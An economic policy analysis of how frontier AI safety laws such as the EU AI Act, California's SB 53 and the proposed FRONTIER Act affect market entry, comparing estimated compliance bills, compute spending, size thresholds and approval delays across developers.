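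AI safety laws raise the same problem, because they are taking effect while the cost of frontier training and investors' willingness to fund it are also changing. If fewer companies start training frontier models in 2027, a yearly count of developers won't be enough to tell whether the laws or the price of compute kept the others out.

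## How compliance spending compares with training costs

Comparing compliance costs with compute costs shows how much a safety law could matter, whereas a yearly count of developers can't separate the effect of safety laws from that of compute prices. Developers that publish accounts report their spending on computing but not on compliance, so most compliance figures are estimates, often by people who support or oppose the law.

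### An estimate from 2023

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a nonprofit that works on AI policy, came out in December 2023, as EU negotiators approached their final round of talks on the AI Act. It priced the strictest text then on the table, the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, which did not survive in that form. The draft required developers to evaluate a model with help from independent experts, document it and run a quality management system. The Future Society made these assumptions about each model:

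- **Internal evaluation:** Five extra staff work full-time for three months at San Francisco salaries, from €200,000 a year for legal and operations staff to €424,906 for researchers. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the work by a third.
- **Outside evaluation:** Experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a flat €30,000, and some of the company's own staff assist them. The work takes one month, or three at 10^26 FLOP. A model that fails needs a second evaluation, which happens 10% of the time at 10^24 FLOP and 90% at 10^26.
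- **Documentation and quality management:** These cost €360,000 for a model of any size, a figure based on the European Commission's estimates for other AI systems.

The last column of the table gives the elasticity of each cost with respect to total investment in a model, calculated from The Future Society's figures.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 | 0.16 |
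| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 | 0.40 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | 0 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €1.41 million | 0.15 |
| Total investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1.99 billion | |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% | |

The overall elasticity is

ε = ln(1.414 / 0.824) / ln(1,993 / 60.7) ≈ 0.15.

At an elasticity of 0.15, a developer that invests ten times as much in a model spends only 1.4 times as much on compliance. For community banks the elasticity is 0.7 to 0.8, so a bank ten times larger spends at least five times as much.

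The 0.15 elasticity follows from the assumptions, since nobody had yet observed a company complying. If internal testing time doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, instead of rising by a third, the elasticity would be 0.28. That is still much lower than the elasticity for banks, but a bank's compliance work grows with its loans and customers, while The Future Society estimated only the cost of work that a developer does once per model.

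The €1.41 million total is probably high for the duties it covers, because the estimate assumes San Francisco pay, which it puts at two to three times the European level, and a pessimistic 90% failure rate for the largest models. But the total leaves out the cost of protecting model weights, the risk of fines and lawsuits, and sales lost while a finished model waits for approval. It also covers only one model. A developer that released four of the largest models in a year would pay up to €5.7 million, or somewhat less if it could reuse its quality system.

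The estimate of five extra staff excludes the red-teaming operation that The Future Society assumed every covered company already had. That assumption was reasonable for the six companies it counted above 10^24 FLOP, which included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An entrant would also have to build that operation, so the estimate describes an incumbent's added cost better than an entrant's full cost.

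The percentages look small partly because the investment figures are large. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as an investment in one model, although a developer can reuse them for the next. This put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million. Measured against $100 million, which is closer to the figure Goldstein and Salib use, compliance would have taken about 1% instead of 0.22%. For a model of 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the investment is a €41 million wage bill, which The Future Society set at half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A follower might spend far less on wages. With no wages at all, compliance would take 4.3% of the investment in a model of that size.

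The Future Society then recommended stricter rules than negotiators were considering, even at 10^24 FLOP, and was very confident that these rules would not hold back innovation. Its calculation doesn't justify that much confidence, because a cost that is small compared with the investment can still exceed the profit a firm expects.

### What developers spend now

The 2023 range no longer covers frontier models. The Future Society knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025 and exceeded its revenue in both years. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting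 $34 Billion*, a newsletter article based on the company's financial documents, attributes most of this to training models.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the cost of answering customers' requests, which grows with sales and so isn't a cost of entry. Epoch AI estimates that research took $4.1 billion, or 60%, of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. At the same share, Anthropic would have been spending about $24 billion a year on research in the third quarter of 2026. The share is probably lower now, because Anthropic's sales have grown so much.

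The best figures for low-cost entrants come from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. Most of the spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

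| Company and period | Research compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's total may be too low, since Epoch AI's own breakdown of company spending shows $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. The training figures are also rough, because Denain and Wu worked them out from the amount of computation:

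cost = FLOP / (chip's peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour.

The H800, a common Nvidia chip in China, can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at peak speed. At 25% utilization (the share of peak speed a chip reaches in practice) and $2.25 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 11.2 million chip-hours and costs about $25 million. With the low and high ends of Denain and Wu's assumptions, the cost ranges from $12 million to $56 million.

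Renting the compute for a training run at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties, costs $25 million, excluding research. The Future Society estimated compliance costs at that scale to be about €0.98 million, or 0.42% of a €234 million investment. The same compliance cost is about 4% of the $25 million rental, ten times the published share.

If DeepSeek's $5 million final training run took the same share of research compute as at the other three companies, between 10% and 23%, DeepSeek would have spent $22 million to $50 million on research compute for that model. Even a low-cost entrant would then have a much larger budget than its headline training cost suggests, which makes a given compliance bill somewhat easier to afford.

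### What compliance might cost now

Much less is known about compliance spending than about training costs. One official US estimate covers a relatively light rule, proposed by the Commerce Department under President Biden, that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the department every three months. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that officials expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers to price a set of privacy rules, that comes to about $34,000 per company per year.

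Three trade groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the rule would cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but such a company has no obvious knowledge of frontier development. Rinehart, who suspects that official figures are too low, asked three chatbots to estimate the hours and got answers from 280 to 1,140, which mostly shows how uncertain any estimate is. Official estimates err in both directions. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that understated a burden by as much as $270 million and another that overstated the time needed by more than 12 million hours.

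Even a perfect estimate of the Commerce rule's cost would be little help in estimating the cost of SB 53 or the EU code, which also require companies to assess and manage dangers. Staff probably account for most of the cost of that work, but Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't separate safety or compliance staff from other staff. MiniMax spent $48 million on all its staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million in the first half of the year.

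For established developers, much of this work isn't new. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft of the EU code with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant text from at least five companies. They note that such text doesn't prove compliance. A company can also describe a practice that it carries out badly.

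Three made-up compliance bills, using The Future Society's prices where possible, cover a reasonable range.

- **Low, $1.5 million a year:** One model of 10^26 FLOP at The Future Society's price.
- **Middle, $20 million a year:** A permanent team of 40 at the average pay in The Future Society's evaluation team costs $12.5 million. Four model releases add $6.1 million, and 200 days of outside auditing add $0.6 million. Lawyers and other advisers bring the total to about $20 million.
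- **High, $200 million a year:** A team of 300 costs $94 million. The other $106 million goes to securing model weights and to the computing power for tests.

The audit price is the weakest of these. The Future Society assumed the $3,000 daily rate and based its flat fee on the cost of certifying products such as electrical equipment, cars and medical devices. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer, so they may be able to charge much more. At $10,000 a day, the 200 days in the middle bill would cost $2 million, raising the total by about 7%.

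### The two bills side by side

The table compares each bill with a year of research compute. For OpenAI, it uses the $10.59 billion the company paid Microsoft in 2025, which may leave out research compute from other suppliers.

| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly research compute | $10.6 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Low bill, $1.5 million | 0.01% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
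| Middle bill, $20 million | 0.2% | 9% | 14% |
| High bill, $200 million | 1.9% | 93% | 142% |
| Bill that would equal 1% | $106 million | $2.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Bill that would equal 5% | $530 million | $11 million | $7 million |
| Bill that would equal 20% | $2.1 billion | $43 million | $28 million |

A compliance bill would have to reach $500 million a year to equal 5% of OpenAI's research compute spending, and even the high bill is well short of that. The gap is widening, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. For MiniMax, the same 5% is $7 million, about the cost of 22 people at the pay assumed above.

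These comparisons ignore legal thresholds, which exempt many small developers from the heavier duties. They also use the same cost for every developer, though a small one would probably pay less than the middle bill. If pay were a third to a half of the San Francisco level and the developer made one release a year, the bill would fall to $6–8 million, or about 5% of MiniMax's research compute. That is enough to affect a company's plans but would rarely decide them.

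The number of firms a rule keeps out depends on how expected profits vary among potential entrants. A rule deters only firms whose surplus (expected operating profit V minus ordinary entry cost K) is between zero and the compliance cost F. If K is a year's research compute and potential entrants' surpluses are spread evenly between −K and K, the rule deters a fraction F/K of the firms that would otherwise have entered, which is the percentage in the table. Under these assumptions, the middle bill would keep out one in 500 entrants at OpenAI's scale and one in seven at MiniMax's.

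If expected surpluses ranged only from a loss of 10% of the budget to a gain of 10%, a range one-tenth as wide, the fraction of entrants deterred would be ten times larger in every case, up to 100%. The middle bill would deter 2% of entrants at OpenAI's scale, 93% at Z.ai's and all of them at MiniMax's.

The wide range is more plausible for frontier AI. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, so its investors were betting on a large and uncertain future profit. Investors can disagree widely about such a profit, so any one of them is unlikely to expect a surplus within a few million dollars of zero. An entrant with a modest and predictable business, such as adapting models for one country's hospitals, could have an expected surplus much closer to zero.

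### How compute can limit entry without any rule

Frontier AI might have only a few leading firms even without regulation. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) offers a general explanation. In some industries, technology fixes the sunk cost of entry, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, so a bigger market has room for more firms. In others, companies choose how much to sink into improving their product through research or advertising. A bigger market makes it worth spending more to win customers, and rivals must match that spending or lose sales. Sutton called these costs endogenous because competition determines them. The cost of competing rises with the size of the market, so the number of firms may not rise at all.

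A simple version of the theory shows the difference. Suppose N identical firms compete for customers who spend R dollars in total, and each earns an operating profit of R/N². If every firm must sink a fixed K to enter, firms keep entering until

R/N² = K, so N = √(R/K).

With fixed costs (K) of $500 million per firm and customer spending (R) of $50 billion, the market has room for ten firms. If customers spend $500 billion, it has room for 31.

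Now let each firm choose the quality of its product, and suppose that a 1% improvement raises its sunk cost by β%. Each firm improves its product until a further gain in sales isn't worth the extra cost, and firms enter until nobody else could make a profit. The solution is

(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

The number of firms that can survive, N, no longer depends on the market's size, R. If β is 8, N is 5.8, so five firms can survive whether customers spend $50 billion or $500 billion. Each firm sinks $1.6 billion in the smaller market and $16 billion in the larger one.

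In the $50 billion market, each of the five firms has $400 million left after its sunk cost. A sixth would leave them all with a loss of about $60 million, so it stays out even without regulation. A compliance bill would have to exceed $400 million to drive out the fifth. But these results are very sensitive to β. If β were 8.34 instead of 8, six firms could survive with only about $1 million left each, and a $20 million bill would bring the number back to five. Nobody knows β for frontier AI nearly that precisely, but Goldstein and Salib claim that each further gain takes a much larger increase in compute, which implies a high β and therefore room for more firms.

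The most expensive AI training run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. Hutcheson (2026) reports in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that infrastructure plans at the largest labs now run from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond the labs' profits. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

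Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than its compute spending, though. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure expense was 3.8 times as high, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the simple model, sunk spending would grow in step with the market. One company's accounts don't test the theory, particularly since they combine research costs with the cost of serving customers, but they don't show spending growing faster than demand.

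Some of the spending is also recoverable. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents out part of its data-center capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A developer that gives up can likewise rent out its chips. It can't recover the money it spent on experiments or on a model that nobody wants, and it still owes whatever it promised to pay under long contracts.

Copying is a bigger problem for the theory. Escalation keeps rivals out only if they have to spend as much as the leader to match its quality. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a technique called distillation. A company that learns from the leader's model can skip much of the research, which could explain why MiniMax spends a high share on final training runs. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which doesn't fit that explanation,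 so the evidence is inconclusive.

The OECD's count of language-model developers grew from 9 to 47 in just over two years, while the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. Many of these developers make cheap, limited models, so they aren't all rivals to OpenAI. Sutton's theory allows for a market in which a few companies escalate their spending while smaller ones serve customers who don't need the best product.

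The OECD found eight developers offering the best performance at some price, but they aren't necessarily close to OpenAI, since a weak model can qualify by being very cheap. Revenue is much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The leading companies still compete on price. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The OECD also credits openly released models with lowering the cost of entry, and a start-up that builds on one avoids much of the cost of compute.

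Most of the 47 developers are probably too small to face the frontier laws' heavier duties, so the count is weak evidence about those laws' effect. The OECD's data come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, so part of the increase could reflect wider coverage.

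## Whether size thresholds shield small developers

Most frontier AI laws require little of a company until it passes a size threshold, then impose the full compliance cost at once, even if the company is only a dollar over. The threshold makes this cost less of a deterrent to a firm deciding whether to enter, because the firm pays it later and only if it succeeds.

The difficulty arises when a firm nears the threshold. California's and New York's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. For a developer at that level that keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of sales, the table shows how much it must grow before crossing the threshold leaves it better off than staying just below.

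| Annual compliance bill | Share of revenue at the line | Extra sales needed to pay for it | Time needed at 50% growth a year | Time needed at 5% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1% | $25 million | 6 weeks | 1 year |
| $20 million | 4% | $100 million | 5 months | 4 years |
| $50 million | 10% | $250 million | 1 year | 8 years |

A developer growing 50% a year has little reason to hold its sales below a $500 million threshold, even if crossing it brings $50 million in compliance costs, but one growing 5% a year might well stop at $499 million. The threshold therefore does the most harm to companies whose growth has already slowed, which are also the least likely to threaten an incumbent.

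Income taxes avoid this kind of jump because a higher rate applies only to income above the line. A developer can't write a safety framework that covers only its revenue above $500 million, so the jump is hard to remove, but a law can soften it. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. If a start-up earns $400 million in 2026 and doubles its sales every year, it passes the line in 2027 but owes the heavier duties only from 2028, when it earns $1.6 billion. A $20 million compliance bill would then take 1.25% of its revenue, instead of the 4% it would take at $500 million.

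### Lines on models and lines on companies

Compute thresholds are much easier to avoid than revenue or spending thresholds because they apply to a model rather than a company, and a developer can choose how long to train a model. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties. Stopping just below the threshold would avoid those duties and save about $2.5 million in compute, based on Epoch AI's middle estimate of $25 million for 10^25 FLOP, though the model would be slightly worse. A company that turns away customers to stay under a $500 million revenue threshold gives up future growth as well as present sales. We should therefore expect more deliberate avoidance of compute thresholds than of revenue thresholds.

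Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect the same thing in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They add that regulators who suspected this would respond by auditing training practices, which would take up every developer's time and money without making models safer.

Such audits would also be hard to settle, because lawmakers have not fully defined training compute. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on its main run, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 generating synthetic data to train on. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 only if the synthetic data counts. California's definition includes the original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models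 that keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could count compute differently, and a small developer would need a lawyer to find out whether its model is covered in each.

The wording matters even more for start-ups that build on someone else's open model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts a company as a frontier developer only if that company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, so a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a huge open model is not covered. Like California's law, the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds the original run to any later fine-tuning, but it is less clear that one company must have done all of it. The natural reading is the same as California's. If an official read it differently, ordinary start-ups could become frontier developers by adapting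 a model they downloaded.

### How a fixed compute line drifts

A FLOP gets cheaper every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers cheaper models over time. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate and assumes that the price of a FLOP falls by 30% a year.

| Training compute | Cost at the start | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $25 million | $9 million | $4 million |
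| 10^26 FLOP | $250 million | $86 million | $42 million |

The starting prices are uncertain. While SB 53 was still a bill in 2025, its supporters estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At that price, start-ups would reach the line about three and a half years sooner than the table implies. With either starting price, a run above the EU's line soon costs less than many start-ups raise in a single funding round.

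Critics often point out that algorithms are improving. The Tech Trenches newsletter essay *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of pretraining (the main training run) roughly triples every year, and concludes that a line aimed at the biggest labs "sinks toward a garage team's reach." That is true of a line based on what a model can do, which is part of the proposal the essay attacks. But better algorithms make it easier to stay under a compute line, because matching a given model takes less compute each year. At that rate, if matching today's best model takes 10^26 FLOP, it would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and about 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A developer that matches the leaders two years late would stay well below the American line and end up close to the EU's.

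The follower benefits, but possibly at no benefit to the public, since a dangerous model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be just as dangerous if it were trained with 10^25. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training could make compute thresholds unsustainable for this reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly used much less than 10^26 FLOP. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the problem to spread as developers get more of their gains from methods other than bigger training runs, because many more companies could then build frontier models.

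Published counts of models above the thresholds seem to conflict, mostly because they use different thresholds and dates. One count is about 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, while Crowell & Moring reported a "handful" above 10^26 in 2026. Both are probably too low for December 2026. Epoch AI put Grok 4 at five times the higher threshold, and Sacks says leading models now use about ten times that threshold. Crowell & Moring projects 30 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and more than 200 in 2030, which implies growth of almost 90% a year. The number of companies should grow more slowly, because one developer can release several models.

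Lawmakers have two ways to keep a compute threshold from catching cheaper models as compute prices fall. They can add a minimum training cost, as California did in a late amendment to SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. At the prices in the table, a run of 10^26 FLOP would fall below $100 million in about two and a half years, and the cost minimum would then exempt models that the compute threshold still caught. Alternatively, lawmakers can keep the compute threshold as a rough first filter and use other conditions to decide exemptions. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended this to California's policy working group, along with periodic reviews and a named official able to update the definitions.

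### Regulating by company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the threshold on a company's spending than on compute. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They argue that spending changes more slowly than model capabilities and that legislators can follow it without understanding reinforcement learning. They also argue that a high threshold reduces the pressure toward market concentration because it never applies to small companies.

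Some risks also come from how companies operate rather than from any one model. A company could fail to stop a rival government from stealing its algorithms, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule that covers only individual models above a certain size would miss both.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are near the frontier that the evasion would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a $1 billion threshold will miss the companies that have them. DeepSeek, which probably spent tens of millions of dollars on research compute for its V3 model, would be far below it. They concede that they have no very good answer for models behind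 the frontier. This is the main drawback of a high threshold, because raising it shields entrants better but also leaves more unregulated.

A spending threshold also gives less protection than a revenue threshold to a well-funded newcomer with no revenue. For example, a laboratory might raise $3 billion, spend $1.2 billion a year on research and train a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP before it has a customer. California would require the short transparency report, incident notices and whistleblower protections. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, the laboratory would face the full set of requirements from the first year, and even a plan to spend $1 billion would trigger them. This may be why a16z, which invests in companies that raise money long before they have revenue, prefers revenue thresholds.

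For this laboratory, though, a $20 million compliance cost is 1.7% of the yearly budget. Few investors willing to risk $3 billion on an unproven product would change their minds over that. A revenue threshold exempts a company that can easily afford to comply and whose model may be as risky as any incumbent's.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would replace the state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties, with each tier adding to the ones below it.

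- **Every developer above 10^26 FLOP** publishes a transparency report on each new model, including its risk assessments, and reports serious incidents.
- **Large developers** also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an independent audit every year.
- **Very large developers** also hire a government-licensed organization to check continually whether their safeguards are adequate.

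The bottom tier asks more of a small developer than California does, because California requires risk assessments in the report only from large companies.

Anthropic's proposal has one set of company thresholds instead of tiers. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino described the draft that leaked in October as a translation into legislative language of the company's June proposals, which appear in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026).

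| | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue | Over $50 million in 36 months | Over $5 billion in 36 months | Over $500 million a year from AI |
| AI development spending | At least $1 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Over $1 billion a year |
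| Revenue and spending | Both | Both | Either |

The period matters as much as the amount. The FRONTIER Act adds up three years, so its large tier begins at an average of about $333 million of spending and $17 million of revenue a year. Anthropic's dollar thresholds are therefore higher than the bill's, although its compute line is ten times lower. (The $1 billion of damage in both texts is part of the definition of a catastrophe and has nothing to do with which companies they cover.)

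The hypothetical laboratory with no sales would meet Anthropic's spending test immediately. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay in the bottom tier until it had earned $50 million in total, which a popular product could earn within weeks. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation toward the $1 billion threshold, so a developer that spends more on them reaches that threshold slightly sooner.

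Sacks claims that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He would be right if compute were its only test, since 10^25 FLOP could cost around $4 million within five years. But if the draft keeps the framework's company-size test, as Cimino's account implies, a start-up earning $40 million and spending $60 million on research would not be covered, however cheap compute becomes. Inflation would lower the real value of the dollar thresholds slowly. At 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after a decade.

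Cheaper compute could bring more companies under the rules, but they would be established ones. As software firms add AI to everything they sell, more of them will earn $500 million a year from AI, and training a model above 10^25 FLOP will become routine. The compute threshold would then exclude hardly anyone, and a large accounting-software company could owe the same duties as OpenAI. This is a fair objection to the 10^25 threshold, but it has little to do with whether the rules shield incumbents from start-ups.

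Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue threshold fivefold. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested about $100 million a year, or about $1 billion of research or capital spending. A company trying to burden small rivals would have had no reason to raise the revenue threshold.

The power to change a threshold later could matter more than where it starts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. This partly answers the worry in *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* that incumbents will let a threshold drift down to cover their rivals, since lobbyists could not get the official to lower it. Lobbyists could still ask the official to delay raising it. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision, and an increase takes effect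 no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. If compute prices fall 30% a year, a training run at the compute threshold would cost about 60% less after two and a half years. Meanwhile, the revenue and spending tests would keep small firms out of the heavier tiers but not the bottom one.

Under the same one-way rule, only Congress could regulate a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP. The EU has more flexibility in both directions, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute. Anthropic suggests in its framework adding a capability threshold over time. Hashim criticizes the leaked draft as rigid because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the draft's coverage thresholds are equally rigid, only Congress could raise them, and a low compute threshold would matter more each year.

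### Who is near the lines

*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, names only five companies that would meet Anthropic's thresholds: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The list may be too short, because any group that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would qualify, which could include Chinese companies such as Alibaba. The article also says that latecomers would have to buy an outrageously expensive entry ticket. That doesn't fit its own list, since under these thresholds a newcomer pays nothing until it earns or spends on a scale that few start-ups ever reach.

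The two Chinese developers that publish accounts, Z.ai and MiniMax, are closer to the FRONTIER Act's large tier than to Anthropic's thresholds. Z.ai's research compute and staff cost about $360 million a year in 2025, which would come to $1.08 billion over three years, just over the spending threshold. MiniMax's cost about $250 million a year, or $760 million over three years. Both figures include all staff, so they slightly overstate research spending. The final training runs for all the models MiniMax released in a year cost about $32 million, enough for roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the American compute threshold. Both companies are outside the large tier for now because of their compute, but a single larger model could put Z.ai in it.

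The next table compares how large a burden a $20 million annual compliance cost would be for a company that had just reached each threshold. The EU row assumes that final training runs take 10% to 23% of a developer's research compute, as they did at the three companies Epoch AI studied.

| Line | Yearly budget or revenue at the line | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | $110–250 million of research compute | 8–18% |
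| FRONTIER Act, large | $333 million of development spending | 6% |
| California and New York, heavier duties | $500 million of revenue | 4% |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | $1 billion of research spending | 2% |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | $3.3 billion of development spending | 0.6% |

The actual cost would differ from law to law, and budgets and revenue are not quite comparable. Still, the EU's threshold exposes small developers most, and it is the only one in the table that doesn't consider company size. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duty, continual outside assessment, applies only to companies so large that $20 million hardly matters to them.

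### Staying small, or selling

A threshold can also change who owns a start-up. An incumbent already has a safety framework, an auditor and a compliance team, so adding one more model to them might cost it $2 million a year. If the start-up would have paid $20 million a year on its own, selling to the incumbent saves $18 million a year. That saving is worth about $180 million today to a buyer that discounts at 10%, and buyer and seller can share it. For a developer with $500 million in revenue and a price of $5 billion, it adds less than 4% to the value of the deal. If compliance would have cost the start-up $50 million a year, the saving adds almost 10%. For a struggling start-up worth only $1 billion, that larger saving is nearly half the price.

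Before a start-up reaches the revenue threshold, the exemption gives it a reason to stay independent. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates' revenue, so a small developer bought by a large company loses its exemption immediately. A minority stake normally doesn't give enough control to make two companies affiliates, so a start-up can usually trade shares for a cloud company's computing power without losing its exemption.

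The exemption therefore helps developers stay independent while they are small, but makes selling more attractive once they have grown enough that they could start to compete seriously with the incumbents. For fast-growing developers, the saving on compliance is too small a part of the sale price to determine whether they sell. A developer whose revenue has stalled near $500 million has more reason to sell. Economists have little data yet to test for that effect, or for a cluster of firms just below the threshold, because California's law is less than a year old and few developers have revenue near $500 million.

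## Approval delays and official discretion as entry costs

A developer that must wait for permission before releasing a model loses sales, and that loss can far exceed the cost of the staff time and fees needed for a safety framework or an audit.

### What a month of waiting costs

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and earns money for twelve months, until better models replace it. To break even, it must earn $1 billion in operating profit in that time, or about $2.7 million a day. If the government delays its release by 30 days and rivals' better models still arrive on schedule, the developer loses about a twelfth of that profit, or roughly $80 million. That is four times the $20 million middle estimate of a year's compliance costs.

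If L is the model's earning life and d the length of the hold, the entry condition V ≥ K + F becomes

V × (1 − d/L) ≥ K + F.

If entry costs $1 billion (K) and there is no other compliance cost, a 30-day hold raises the operating profit (V) a firm needs from $1 billion to about $1.09 billion. The hold therefore deters firms that would otherwise expect a surplus of less than about $90 million.

The cost of delay grows with the value of the model, unlike the cost of paperwork. The table shows models that would just break even over twelve months if they faced no hold or compliance bill.

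| Cost of the model | Profit lost to a 30-day hold | Hold as a share of cost | $20 million compliance bill as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $2 million | 8% | 80% |
| $250 million | $21 million | 8% | 8% |
| $1 billion | $82 million | 8% | 2% |
| $5 billion | $411 million | 8% | 0.4% |

Waiting for approval costs a developer more than the paperwork only if its model costs more than about $240 million. A follower with a cheaper model would lose more from compliance costs than from the delay if it had to pay those costs in full.

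The $80 million figure assumes that the model earns the same profit every month. If profit fell steadily to zero over the year, the first month would be worth about $160 million. The loss is much smaller if every developer has to wait, because rivals' next models also arrive a month late. Each model then earns for as long as before, but the profit comes later. The loss in that case is a month's return on $1 billion, which is about $8 million for an incumbent that could earn 10% a year elsewhere and about $22 million for a start-up whose investors expect 30%.

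A selective hold costs large and small developers the same share of their model's value, so it favors incumbents only if they have some other advantage. They might get faster clearance, perhaps because officials already know their staff and tests, or they might have an older product that keeps earning. Suppose an incumbent earns $50 million a month from its previous model and would earn $82 million with the new one. A month's hold costs the incumbent $32 million, but an entrant whose only model would earn the same $82 million loses all of it and still has to pay its staff.

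Uncertainty about the length of the hold also hurts an entrant more than an incumbent. If a hold lasts either zero or 60 days with equal odds, the average is still 30 days, and an incumbent that releases several models a year can plan around that average. A start-up with enough cash for 45 days after its planned launch would have an even chance of running out of money before release, unless its investors put in more.

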